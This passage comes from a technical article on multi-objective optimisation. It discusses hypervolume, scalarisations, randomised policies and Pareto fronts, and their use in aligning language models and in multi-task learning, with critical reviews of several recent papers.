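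Hypervolume and the approximation ratio can still differ a lot in sensitivity. Friedrich and colleagues use the front $f(x) = 3 - x$ between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, with solutions at 1, 1.6 and 2 and a reference point at (0.5, 0.25). The hypervolume is 1.865 and the approximation ratio is 1.25. Moving the middle solution to 1.5 improves the ratio to 1.20 but raises the hypervolume by only about 0.5%, to 1.875. Two sets with nearly equal hypervolume may therefore differ noticeably in coverage.

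### The cost of computing it

For two objectives, an algorithm can compute hypervolume by sorting the $n$ solutions by one score and adding up the strips, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$. Three objectives need a cleverer method, but its running time grows at the same rate. With more objectives, the running time grows faster. For $m \geq 7$ objectives, Friedrich and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows as $n^{(m+2)/3}$. With 1,000 solutions and ten objectives, that is about $10^{12}$ steps, ignoring constants, compared with about $10^4$ for two or three objectives.

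Computing hypervolume exactly is #P-hard when the number of objectives is part of the input. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even deciding whether a given solution contributes the least to the hypervolume is #P-hard.

Estimating hypervolume takes much less computation than calculating it exactly. A program can draw random points in a box that encloses the dominated region and count how many of them the set dominates. This works well for the total but may fail for a single solution's contribution, which can be a region so small that almost no random point lands in it.

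### Guiding a search

Evolutionary algorithms were the first to use hypervolume as a target. SMS-EMOA, one of the best-known, adds one new solution at a time to its population and then discards a solution that contributes least to the hypervolume. If the population has room for two and the candidates are A, B and C, it discards A or B when the reference point is (−1, −1), but C when the reference point is (−5, −5).

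An algorithm that replaces one solution at a time can get stuck below the maximum hypervolume. On a flat triangular front with three objectives, Shang and colleagues found sets with more hypervolume than the evenly spaced one, but proved that no single replacement increases the hypervolume of the evenly spaced set. Such an algorithm would therefore stay at that set if it reached it. This would matter little to most users, who usually want an even spread.

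In Bayesian optimisation, each evaluation, perhaps a laboratory test or a long simulation, takes a lot of time or money. The algorithm fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. It could choose the trial with the highest expected gain in hypervolume, but this requires computing hypervolumes repeatedly. Golovin and Zhang (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, replace the volume with an average over random scalarisations.

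Their formula follows from measuring the region in polar coordinates. Draw a ray from the reference point $z$ in a random direction $\lambda$ with non-negative coordinates and length 1. The ray leaves the box of a solution $y$ at distance $\min_i (y_i - z_i)/\lambda_i$, and it leaves the whole dominated region at the largest of these distances. Raising this distance to the power $m$ and averaging over all directions gives the volume, up to a constant:

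$$\mathrm{HV}_z(S) = c_m\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda\!\left[\max_{y \in S}\, \min_i \Bigl(\frac{y_i - z_i}{\lambda_i}\Bigr)^{m}\right].$$

The formula assumes that every solution is at least as good as the reference point $z$. With two objectives, $c_2 = \pi/4$. For each direction, the inner expression ranks solutions exactly as an achievement function does, with the reference point as the aspiration and $1/\lambda_i$ as the weights, so it can select solutions in a dent in the front. When the reference point is (−1, −1), C ranks first in about 75% of directions, and A or B ranks first in the rest. Moving the reference point to (−5, −5) reduces C's share to about 35%.

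The algorithm draws one direction per trial and optimises that scalarisation. Golovin and Zhang prove that after $T$ trials the shortfall in hypervolume shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, for common choices of model. They also show that any single-objective algorithm can reach an error of $\epsilon$ by solving on the order of $1/\epsilon^m$ random scalarisations, where $m$ is the number of objectives. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 100 scalarisations for two objectives and 100,000 for five. On a standard set of two-objective test functions, their method consistently beat evolutionary algorithms. Its advantage over other scalarisations was smaller when the front was even partly convex.

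### Giving credit to the ends

A reference point at (0, 0) gives A and B no credit at all, because each has a zero on one objective. Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*, proposes a measure that avoids this. Magnitude is a notion of size from geometry, and for the region that a set dominates in two dimensions it equals

$$1 + \frac{X + Y}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{HV}}{4},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the largest leads over the reference point on each objective. From (0, 0), {A, B} scores 11 and {C} scores 9. {A, B} also stays ahead from (−1, −1) and (−5, −5), so the ranking no longer flips.

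With more objectives, the formula for magnitude adds up the volumes of the region's projections onto every combination of axes, giving each a positive weight. If one dominated region strictly contains another, at least one of its projections has a larger volume. Emmerich uses this to prove that a dominating set always has the higher magnitude, even if the difference lies entirely on the boundary. Computing the projections multiplies the computation time by at most $2^m - 1$. In Emmerich's numerical tests, sets with maximal magnitude tended to include the boundary of the front, while sets with maximal hypervolume filled the interior.

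The drawback is that units matter again, because the formula adds lengths to areas. Doubling all scores in the three-option example doubles the lengths but quadruples the areas. With the reference point at (0, 0), {A, B} then scores 21 and {C} scores 25, so {C} wins. Hypervolume would rank the two sets the same way in both units.

### Hypervolume as a multiplier on the reward

Researchers have used hypervolume both to steer the training of language models and to grade the results. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to steer training in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems from the Math500 dataset. They used simple rules to score each answer on correctness, brevity compared with earlier answers, and whether it set out its steps with words such as "first"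 and "second".

The method keeps a list of the non-dominated results that earlier versions of the model achieved on validation problems. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to each of 64 problems, and combine each answer's scores into a weighted sum with fixed weights.
2. Multiply all these sums by the current multiplier, and update the model.
3. Test the new model on the validation problems, and calculate how much hypervolume $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ its result adds to the list.
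4. Set the multiplier for the next step to $0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV})$.

The multiplier is 0.5 if the new model adds nothing, about 0.65 if it adds 0.1, about 1.64 if it adds 1, and never more than 2. Because every answer in a step gets the same multiplier, it cannot make a short answer more valuable relative to a correct one. The ratio of the weights stays the same, and so does the ranking of the answers. The method therefore can't recover the trade-offs that fixed weights miss, which is the problem that Lu and colleagues set out to solve. (Their second method, which uses gradients, does change the weights.)

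With one of the three training algorithms they used, even the size of the multiplier should hardly matter. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and rates each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a multiplier $c$ scales every reward, then

$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\,\bar r}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

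so $c$ cancels. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and doubling them first gives the same four numbers. Only a tiny constant that programs add to $\sigma$, to avoid dividing by zero, stops the cancellation from being exact. In GRPO's original form, the KL penalty sits outside the reward, so its relative strength doesn't change either. A multiplier of zero would matter, because it would erase all differences between answers, but the floor of 0.5 prevents that.

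REINFORCE and RLOO, the other two algorithms, don't divide by the standard deviation in their basic forms, so the multiplier scales the whole update, much as a change in the learning rate would. A step that follows an improvement in hypervolume is up to four times as large as one that doesn't.

The results below are averages over the non-dominated versions of the model from each training run. Each entry gives accuracy, answer length in tokens (lower is better) and clarity.

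| Algorithm | Emphasis of the weights | Fixed weights only | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO | Balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO | Efficiency | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE | Balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
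| REINFORCE | Efficiency | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO | Accuracy | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO | Balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO | Efficiency | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

The multiplier improved all three averages in four of the nine settings and gave mixed results in the other five. No choice of weights benefited under all three algorithms. Accuracy rose in seven settings, but mostly by less than two percentage points. Math500 has 500 problems, so a single model's accuracy has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. The largest accuracy gain occurred under GRPO, where the multiplier should cancel, which suggests chance variation between runs can produce differences of this size.

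The multiplier also did not speed up training much. The average number of steps to reach the front fell from 66.5 to 64.0 with GRPO but rose slightly with the other two algorithms. With REINFORCE, balanced weights produced the highest multipliers and worse results than the other two weight settings. Lu and colleagues attribute the worse results to overly aggressive updates, as one would expect if the multiplier acts as a learning rate.

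### Training several policies for hypervolume

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses hypervolume as the training objective. Its algorithm, HaM, trains several policies together so that they cover different trade-offs. To save memory, the policies share one network and differ only in the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word.

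HaM learns from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses. For policy $k$ and objective $j$, it calculates

$$L_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_j(x,y)\,\log \pi_k(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

which is high if the policy gives high probability to responses that score well on objective $j$. It rescales this to $\max(0,\, 1 + L_{jk}/z)$, where $z$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each policy then has a vector of values between 0 and 1, and gradient steps increase the hypervolume of these vectors from the origin. Choosing $z$ amounts to choosing the reference point.

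The gradient for each policy is a weighted sum of the gradients for its objectives, and the other policies determine the weights. In the three-option example with the reference point at (−1, −1), a small improvement in A's first score adds a strip 1 high, while the same improvement in its second score adds a strip 6 wide. A's second objective, its weaker one, therefore gets six times the weight of its first. C's two strips are both 4 long, so its objectives get equal weights. A dominated policy has zero gradient because a small improvement adds no volume, so only changes in the shared network can move it.

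HaM's hypervolume measures how well each policy imitates responses from the dataset, not the rewards that the policies' own responses earn. A gain in one need not produce a gain in the other. The exact formula adds or subtracts a term for the overlap of every subset of policies, so it has 31 terms for the five policies in most of the experiments and over a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest random scalarisations for larger numbers of policies but didn't need them.

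They tested HaM on OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. One baseline trained five models on weighted sums. The other, Rewards-in-Context, writes the desired scores into the prompt. There were four tasks, each with three training set-ups, and they combined objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. HaM's front dominated those of both baselines in 6 of the 12 comparisons, including all three that paired harmlessness with humour. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both baselines in one set-up, only the weighted sums in another, and neither in the third.

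These results are hard to interpret because of how Mukherjee and colleagues drew the fronts. They sorted 200 test prompts into clusters, and each point shows one policy's average scores on one cluster. If one cluster contains only innocent questions, most policies will score well on harmlessness there, and those points may dominate the points from harder clusters. The front then partly reflects which prompts are easy. A front drawn from each policy's average scores over all the prompts would show more directly which trade-offs the policies offer.

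### Scores that depend on the competitors

The way researchers choose the reference point is a further weakness of hypervolume as a grade for finished models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) introduce MAESTRO in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a method that trains one model to follow weights stated in the prompt. To compare MAESTRO with other methods, they set the reference point by taking the worst score any method received on each objective, at any weights, and subtracting a tenth of the range. The reference point therefore depends on which methods are in the comparison.

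Suppose one method returns A and B and another returns C. The worst score on each objective is 0 and the range is 10, so the reference point is (−1, −1) and the second method has the larger hypervolume, 25 to 21. Now add a third method whose only result is (−1, −1), which A, B and C all dominate. The range grows to 11 and the reference point moves to (−2.1, −2.1). The first method now has the larger hypervolume, 46.4 to 37.2, although neither method's results have changed.

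A weak baseline can thus determine which of two stronger methods has the higher hypervolume. Two papers that use the same prompts and reward models but different baselines will also report different hypervolumes for identical results. Friedrich and colleagues similarly objected to reference points that change during a search, because they make hypervolumes very hard to compare.

MAESTRO's advantage on two of the three tasks doesn't seem to depend on this. With harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, its hypervolume over five runs was 10.59, against 9.48 for the best competitor, Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models. MAESTRO also led on average weighted reward, which needs no reference point, by 1.32 to 1.12. With humour and helpfulness as the objectives, it led on both measures.

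On the summarisation task, by contrast, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 (standard deviation 0.111) and Bone Soups' was 1.470, so the two were practically tied. MAESTRO came third on average weighted reward, with 0.604. Panacea, another method that trains one model for all weights, came first with 0.670, although it had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, at 0.790. Lee and colleagues call MAESTRO the best on all three tasks by hypervolume, but a different reference point could easily change the order on summarisation.

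Researchers could avoid the problem by fixing the reference point before they run any method, for example at a set distance below the scores of the untrained model. If they also published the objective vectors on each front, anyone could recompute the hypervolumes with another reference point and check whether the ranking holds.

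## When does randomising between policies fill the gaps a weighted sum leaves?

No weighted sum selects C (4, 4) when the other options are A (10, 0) and B (0, 10). If we may toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, we score (5, 5) on average. This dominates C, so C is no longer on the front and a method has no need to select it. Choosing A with probability $p$ scores $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$ on average. These mixtures cover the whole line from A to B, and those with $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 dominate C.

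Randomising also closes the duality gap that appeared when we required the second objective to be at least 3. A 70/30 mixture of A and B scores (7, 3), so it meets the requirement on average. The multiplier algorithm was already switching between A and B in those proportions, and it failed only because we wanted a single option.

Mixing the two extremes can be worse than mixing one of them with a policy between them. If C were at (6, 6), an 80/20 mixture of A and B would score (8, 2), while an even mixture of A and C would score (8, 3). The front would then be two segments, from A to C and from C to B, and only mixtures of neighbouring corners would lie on it.

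### From one coin toss to a sequence of decisions

An agent that acts repeatedly can choose a policy at random once, at the start, and follow it to the end. Vamplew and colleagues described such mixture policies in 2009. A mixture policy's average scores are weighted averages of the original policies' scores. Most trained policies instead randomise afresh at every step, and it is less clear that they can attain every compromise.

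Averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't necessarily average their scores. Suppose a worker starts in a job that earns one point a day on the first objective and can, on any day including the first, move permanently to a job that earns one point a day on the second. Each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Staying for ever scores (10, 0) and moving at once scores (0, 10), the same as A and B. Averaging the action probabilities means tossing a fair coin every morning to decide whether to move. This scores about (0.9, 9.1) rather than (5, 5), because the coin soon comes up "move".

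The way round this is to average how often each action occurs. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, here 0.9, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The average total reward on objective $i$ is then

$$J_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\mu$. A list of non-negative shares is attainable if and only if the time spent in each state matches the time flowing into it:

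$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Here $p_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These conditions are all linear, so if two lists of shares satisfy them, every average of the two does too. The policy that produces a given list takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

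$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

The worker who always stays spends all the time on "stay", while the one who moves at once spends 0.1 of the time on "move" and 0.9 in the second job. The average of the two is 0.5 on "stay", 0.05 on "move" and 0.45 in the second job. A policy that stays with probability 0.5/0.55, or 10/11, each morning produces this average and scores exactly (5, 5).

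With finitely many states and actions, the attainable shares form a convex polytope, and so do the objective vectors, because they are linear in the shares. By the converse theorem for weighted sums, every point on the front of randomised policies therefore maximises some weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues show that positive weights are always enough. The front of a polytope has no point like (1, 0) on the quarter disc, which needed a zero weight.

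Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the attainable set is convex by showing how small changes to a policy move its scores. They pointed out that convexity also follows from work on constrained decision problems in the 1980s and 1990s. Yet they report that for more than a decade the literature had described the set as irregular for policies that randomise at each step. They trace this view to a 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues, and call it the key reason for the belief that weighted sums can't find every Pareto optimal policy.

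### How many policies are enough

Every corner of the polytope is achieved by a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that includes, for every choice of weights, at least one with the highest weighted sum. For A, B and C, {A, B} is a convex coverage set. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that mixing members of a convex coverage set of deterministic policies gives the whole front of randomised ones. Someone who allows randomisation and judges policies by their averages therefore doesn't need to search for C.

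Each mixture needs only a few policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) considers any function of the $K$ average scores that improves whenever one score improves and the rest stay the same. It proves that mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to reach the function's optimum. This is because the front lies on faces with at most $K-1$ dimensions, and any point on such a face is an average of at most $K$ corners. With two objectives, two policies are enough, even if the function is nonlinear.

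Finding the corners can also take less work than trying many weights. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, barring exact coincidences in the rewards and probabilities. The algorithm finds a first corner by optimising one weighted sum. It then checks the policies that differ from that corner in a single action, and moves along the edges of the front. With 100 states and five actions, each corner has 400 such neighbours. A language model has a separate state for every possible beginning of a text, so it would have too many neighbours to list.

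Sometimes a deterministic policy can fill the gap without randomising. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982), in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three rewards arranged much like A, B and C. With our numbers and a discount factor of 0.9, alternating between A and B, starting with A, gives a discounted average of about (5.26, 4.74) per step. This dominates always choosing C, but the agent has to remember which reward it chose last. It also works only if later steps are not discounted too heavily, which here means a discount factor of at least 2/3.

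### Why the solution still jumps

Although suitable weights exist for every point, an optimiser may never return the mixtures. At $w = 0.5$, A, B and all their mixtures tie, so the optimiser may return any of them. At any other weight, a single corner is optimal. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost all weights lead to corners, even though almost all of the front lies between them. Many algorithms are also built to return a deterministic policy, because an ordinary single-reward problem always has one that is optimal.

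Chebyshev scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues prefer for this reason, removes the tie. It chooses A with probability $w$, just as it gave the farmer $10w$ tonnes of wheat. The smooth version with $\mu = 1$ chooses A with probability

$$p = w + \frac{1}{10}\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At $w = 0.5$ it splits evenly, and at $w = 0.6$ it chooses A about 64% of the time.

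*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that, for any positive weights, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation has exactly one best objective vector, which moves continuously as the weights change. Several policies may share that vector. The paper's algorithm reaches it through a series of weighted sums. At each step, it gives more weight to objectives with large weighted shortfalls, then improves the weighted sum subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Because this reference policy is updated at every step, the penalty limits the size of each step without moving the final result off the Pareto front.

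### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

The KL penalty used for language models, which is measured against a fixed reference policy, removes ties even with an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose two different policies tied for the best penalised score. Their average would have the average of their rewards but a penalty below the average of their penalties, because KL divergence is strictly convex. It would therefore score higher than both, which contradicts their being best, so there is only one best policy.

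For a single response, the formula for one reward still gives that policy if the weighted sum $w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2$ is used as the reward. With a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 1$ and equal weights, A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, as before. The formula changes smoothly with $w$, so nearby weights give nearby policies. Jiang and colleagues prove the same for sequences of decisions, provided that the policies visit every state often enough. Evenly spaced weights can still give very unevenly spaced policies, as in the earlier comparison.

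This policy scores about (4.84, 4.84), slightly less than the (5, 5) of a fair coin toss between A and B. It gives C some probability because that keeps it closer to the reference policy. Its value after the penalty is 4.76, compared with 4.59 for the coin toss. It is optimal for the penalised objectives, but the coin toss dominates it on reward alone.

A smaller $\beta$ brings the solution closer to the front of unpenalised rewards and makes the jump from B to A sharper. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of A against B go from 1:9 to 9:1 as $w$ rises from about 0.39 to 0.61. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same change happens between 0.489 and 0.511. A larger $\beta$ makes the change more gradual, but the solution can no longer reach the ends of the front. At $\beta = 5$, even putting all the weight on the first objective gives an average reward of about (7.8, 1.8) instead of (10, 0).

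Lu, Herman and Yu recommend a closely related remedy, which is to add an entropy bonus to every objective's reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For a single choice, the bonus equals a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. They prove that, with the bonus, each set of positive weights has a unique best objective vector, which changes continuously with the weights. They also warn of the same trade-off between stability and reward.

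The reference policy also determines how the penalised policy splits a tie. If it gives A twice as often as B, then with equal weights the penalised policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the average scores approach (6.7, 3.3). Equal weights therefore give a balanced result here only if the reference policy gives A and B equally often.

### Do fixed weights provably miss part of the front?

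Papers on training language models often cite these gaps as a reason to replace fixed weights with a more elaborate method. Lu, Wang and colleagues, whose hypervolume multiplier was discussed earlier, write that fixed-weight scalarisation "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". The geometric theorem is correct, but it is an open question whether language models have non-convex fronts.

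Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues, but that survey shows that weighted sums are sufficient when policies may randomise and people judge them by their average results. In their own evaluation, Lu, Wang and colleagues use the average accuracy, length and clarity of answers sampled from a model. Among all possible randomised policies, the front for such averages never curves inward.

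Their other argument is that the mapping from a network's parameters to its objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex, which is true but doesn't show that the front has a dent. For example, a policy with one parameter $\theta$ might choose A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B otherwise. Its scores are non-linear functions of $\theta$, and neither is convex or concave. Yet as $\theta$ varies, the objective vector moves along the straight line between A and B. Whether the front is convex depends on which objective vectors are attainable, and the curvature of the mapping doesn't determine that.

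A dent can appear if the network can't represent every randomised policy. Suppose a response consists of two words, each "yes" or "no". "Yes yes" is full compliance (A), "no no" is a refusal (B), and one of each is a hedged half-answer (C). A crude network picks each word independently, with probability $q$ of "yes". It produces A with probability $q^2$, B with probability $(1-q)^2$ and C the rest of the time, so its scores are

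$$f_1 = 8q + 2q^2, \qquad f_2 = 10 - 12q + 2q^2.$$

At $q = 0.5$ the network scores (4.5, 4.5). No other setting of this network dominates that score, because raising $q$ always improves the first objective and worsens the second. For any fixed weights, the weighted sum is $2q^2$ plus a linear function of $q$, so it curves upwards and has its maximum at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. Fixed weights therefore return only A or B, and the claim is correct for this network.

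If the second word could depend on the first, the network could pick either first word with equal probability and then repeat it, which would score (5, 5). Real language models condition each word on the earlier ones, so they don't have this limitation. But they have finite capacity and share parameters across all prompts, and developers often train only a small fraction of those parameters. The policies they can represent therefore need not form a convex set, and how far the set departs from convexity has to be measured.

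A developer can also fill the gap without changing the network, by keeping two trained models and choosing between them at random for each response. Varying the probability of choosing each model gives every average on the line between their scores. By the same argument about faces, $K$ objectives require at most $K$ models. The extra models take up memory, and users see noticeably different behaviour from one response to the next.

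Fixed weights can also fail when policies are deterministic. A language model is deterministic if it always returns the most likely next word instead of sampling. With one prompt and the options A, B and C, such a model cannot reach (5, 5), and a weighted sum does not select C.

With many prompts, the gaps become small even without randomness. If A, B and C are the possible answers to each of 1,000 equally common prompts, a deterministic model can answer 500 with A and 500 with B and score (5, 5) on average. Varying the split gives 1,001 evenly spaced averages on the line from A to B, 0.01 apart on each objective.

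Ties are also less of a problem when prompts differ. Suppose half of all requests are risky, with the scores of A and B as before. The other half are mild, so refusing them scores only (0, 2), while complying still scores (10, 0). For any weight on the first objective between 1/6 and 1/2, maximising the weighted sum means refusing the risky requests and complying with the mild ones, which gives an average score of (5, 5). With more varied prompts, changing the weight switches the response to one kind of prompt at a time, so the average moves in many small steps.

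### Balanced on average or balanced every time

These results all concern averages. If every response has to be balanced, tossing a coin between A and B always fails, because each outcome scores zero on one of the objectives. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate for a related reason, even if it is efficient on average. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a daily commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort either over the month or on each journey. These two aims require different methods.

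Let $R$ be the vector of scores from one response, and let $u$ be a utility function that turns such a vector into a single number. The *utility of the average* is $u(\mathbb{E}[R])$, and the *average of the utility* is $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$. Peng, Tian and Fain call the average of the utility the expected scalarised return in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. For a weighted sum the two quantities are equal, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utility functions they can rank policies in opposite orders. In the table, the utility of a response is the lower of its two scores.

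| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal weights with KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | (4.84, 4.84) | 4.84 | 0.62 |

The coin toss is best by the first criterion and ties for worst by the second. The KL-penalised policy looks almost as balanced as the coin toss on average, but about 84% of its responses score zero on one objective, which a plot of average rewards would not show.

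Which criterion is appropriate depends on whether a surplus in one response can make up for a shortfall in another. For computation it usually can, because a long answer and a short one together use as much as two medium ones. Luo and Pappas give a similar case from engineering, in which hardware wears out disproportionately fast as it communicates more often. Wear is a non-linear function of the average communication frequency, so the utility of the average is the natural choice. For harmlessness, a surplus can't make up for a shortfall, since a dangerous answer to one user doesn't become acceptable because another user got an unnecessary refusal.

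For single responses, the average of the utility is easy to optimise. For each prompt it equals $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,u(r(x,y))$, which is linear in the policy's probabilities, so randomising can never beat the best single response. A developer can compute $u$ from each response's scores and use it as an ordinary reward. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, with the same uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives C about 96% of the time. A weighted sum could not achieve this even with better weights or randomisation, because for any weights the policy gives A or B more often than C.

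To use the utility of the average, we must also choose which responses to average over. Averaged over all prompts, the policy that refuses risky requests and complies with mild ones scores (5, 5), while tossing a coin on every prompt scores only (5, 3). But someone who judges each prompt separately can't rank these two policies, because only the coin gives any helpfulness on risky requests. Lu, Herman and Yu find the same effect for starting states in a sequential problem. Some policies can't be improved from all states at once but lie well inside the front when judged from one state alone. Applying the same fixed weights in every state misses these policies.

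In longer interactions, the average of the utility is harder to optimise because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned, even when the situation and the available actions are the same. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility is the lower of two running totals, and the last action adds either (4, 4) or (0, 5). An agent that has collected (5, 0) should take (0, 5), for totals of (5, 5), while one that has collected (3, 3) should take (4, 4), for totals of (7, 7). Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that rewards add up, so that the past doesn't matter once the current state is known. Peng and colleagues extend the standard equations so that the agent also keeps track of the time and its accumulated rewards. A language model doing the equivalent in a conversation would choose each reply based on how helpful and how harmless its earlier replies were.

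## Does the choice of scalarisation matter when neural networks are trained?

Most guarantees for scalarisations assume that the solver finds the optimum. Training a neural network rarely achieves this, because gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps and may stop far from the best solution. A scalarisation with weaker guarantees may therefore do better if it is easier to optimise. Researchers first argued about this in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. The tasks share most of the parameters, and training tries to minimise a separate loss for each task.

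### A step that lowers every loss

The standard approach was to minimise a weighted sum of the losses. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, objected that this makes sense only if the tasks don't compete, and that good weights take an expensive search to find. They turned instead to multiple-gradient descent (MGDA), an algorithm that Désidéri published in 2012. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of loss $i$, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. At each step, the algorithm solves

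$$\min_{\alpha} \Bigl\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Bigr\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the resulting vector $g^*$. This vector is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so moving from $g^*$ towards any $g_i$ can't make it shorter. It follows that $g_i \cdot g^* \ge \|g^*\|^2$ for every task, and a small enough step lowers every loss unless $g^*$ is zero.

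With two tasks, the weight on the first gradient is

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). A step with equal weights lowers the first loss quickly but raises the second. The formula gives the first gradient a weight of about 0.29, and both losses then fall at the same rate.

The algorithm stops when $g^*$ is zero, a condition called Pareto stationarity. Pareto optimal solutions satisfy this condition, but some worse solutions can too. The algorithm also doesn't let the developer choose the trade-off. If the losses are $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$, every $x$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. Minimising an equally weighted sum leads to 0.5 from any starting point, whereas MGDA leads to 0 from starting points below 0 and to 1 from starting points above 1.

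Computing a separate gradient for each task multiplies the computation needed for training. Sener and Koltun avoided most of this by using gradients with respect to the network's shared internal representation, which a single backward pass provides. On CelebA, 200,000 photographs of faces labelled for 40 attributes, this cut the training time from 430 hours to 16. Their method's average error was 8.25%, compared with 9.62% for equal weights and 8.77% for 40 separate networks. On images of two overlapping digits, their method performed as well as two separate networks, while none of the fixed weightings they tried did.

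The guarantee that every loss falls is weaker in practice, because each gradient comes from a small random batch of examples. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) warns that this noise biases both the weights on the losses and the direction of the step. Suppose there is one parameter and both true gradients are 1, but each loss has its own batch, which gives 3 or −1 with equal probability. When the two gradients have opposite signs, their shortest weighted average is zero, so the network doesn't move. The average movement per step is 0.5, while an equally weighted sum would average 1. Later variants of the algorithm correct for this bias.

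### The dispute of 2022

Many other special optimisers followed. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's. In 2022, two groups tested whether these methods beat weighted sums.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several special optimisers with a plain sum of the losses. They gave every method the usual protections against overfitting and chose models using separate validation data. On CelebA, the plain sum reached an accuracy of 90.9%, while the special optimisers ranged from 90.2% (MGDA) to 91.0%. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks, no special optimiser did significantly better than the plain sum. Each run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a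 week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimisers looked good because they reduce overfitting. Without any protection against overfitting, the plain sum quickly brought every task's training loss on CelebA close to its minimum. The tasks therefore hardly competed on the training data, and the difficulty was doing well on new photographs. Kurin and colleagues also prove that MGDA can stop wherever the plain sum can and at many other points, such as any point where two tasks' gradients point in opposite directions. Stopping short of the minimum can have much the same effect as ending training early, a common remedy for overfitting.

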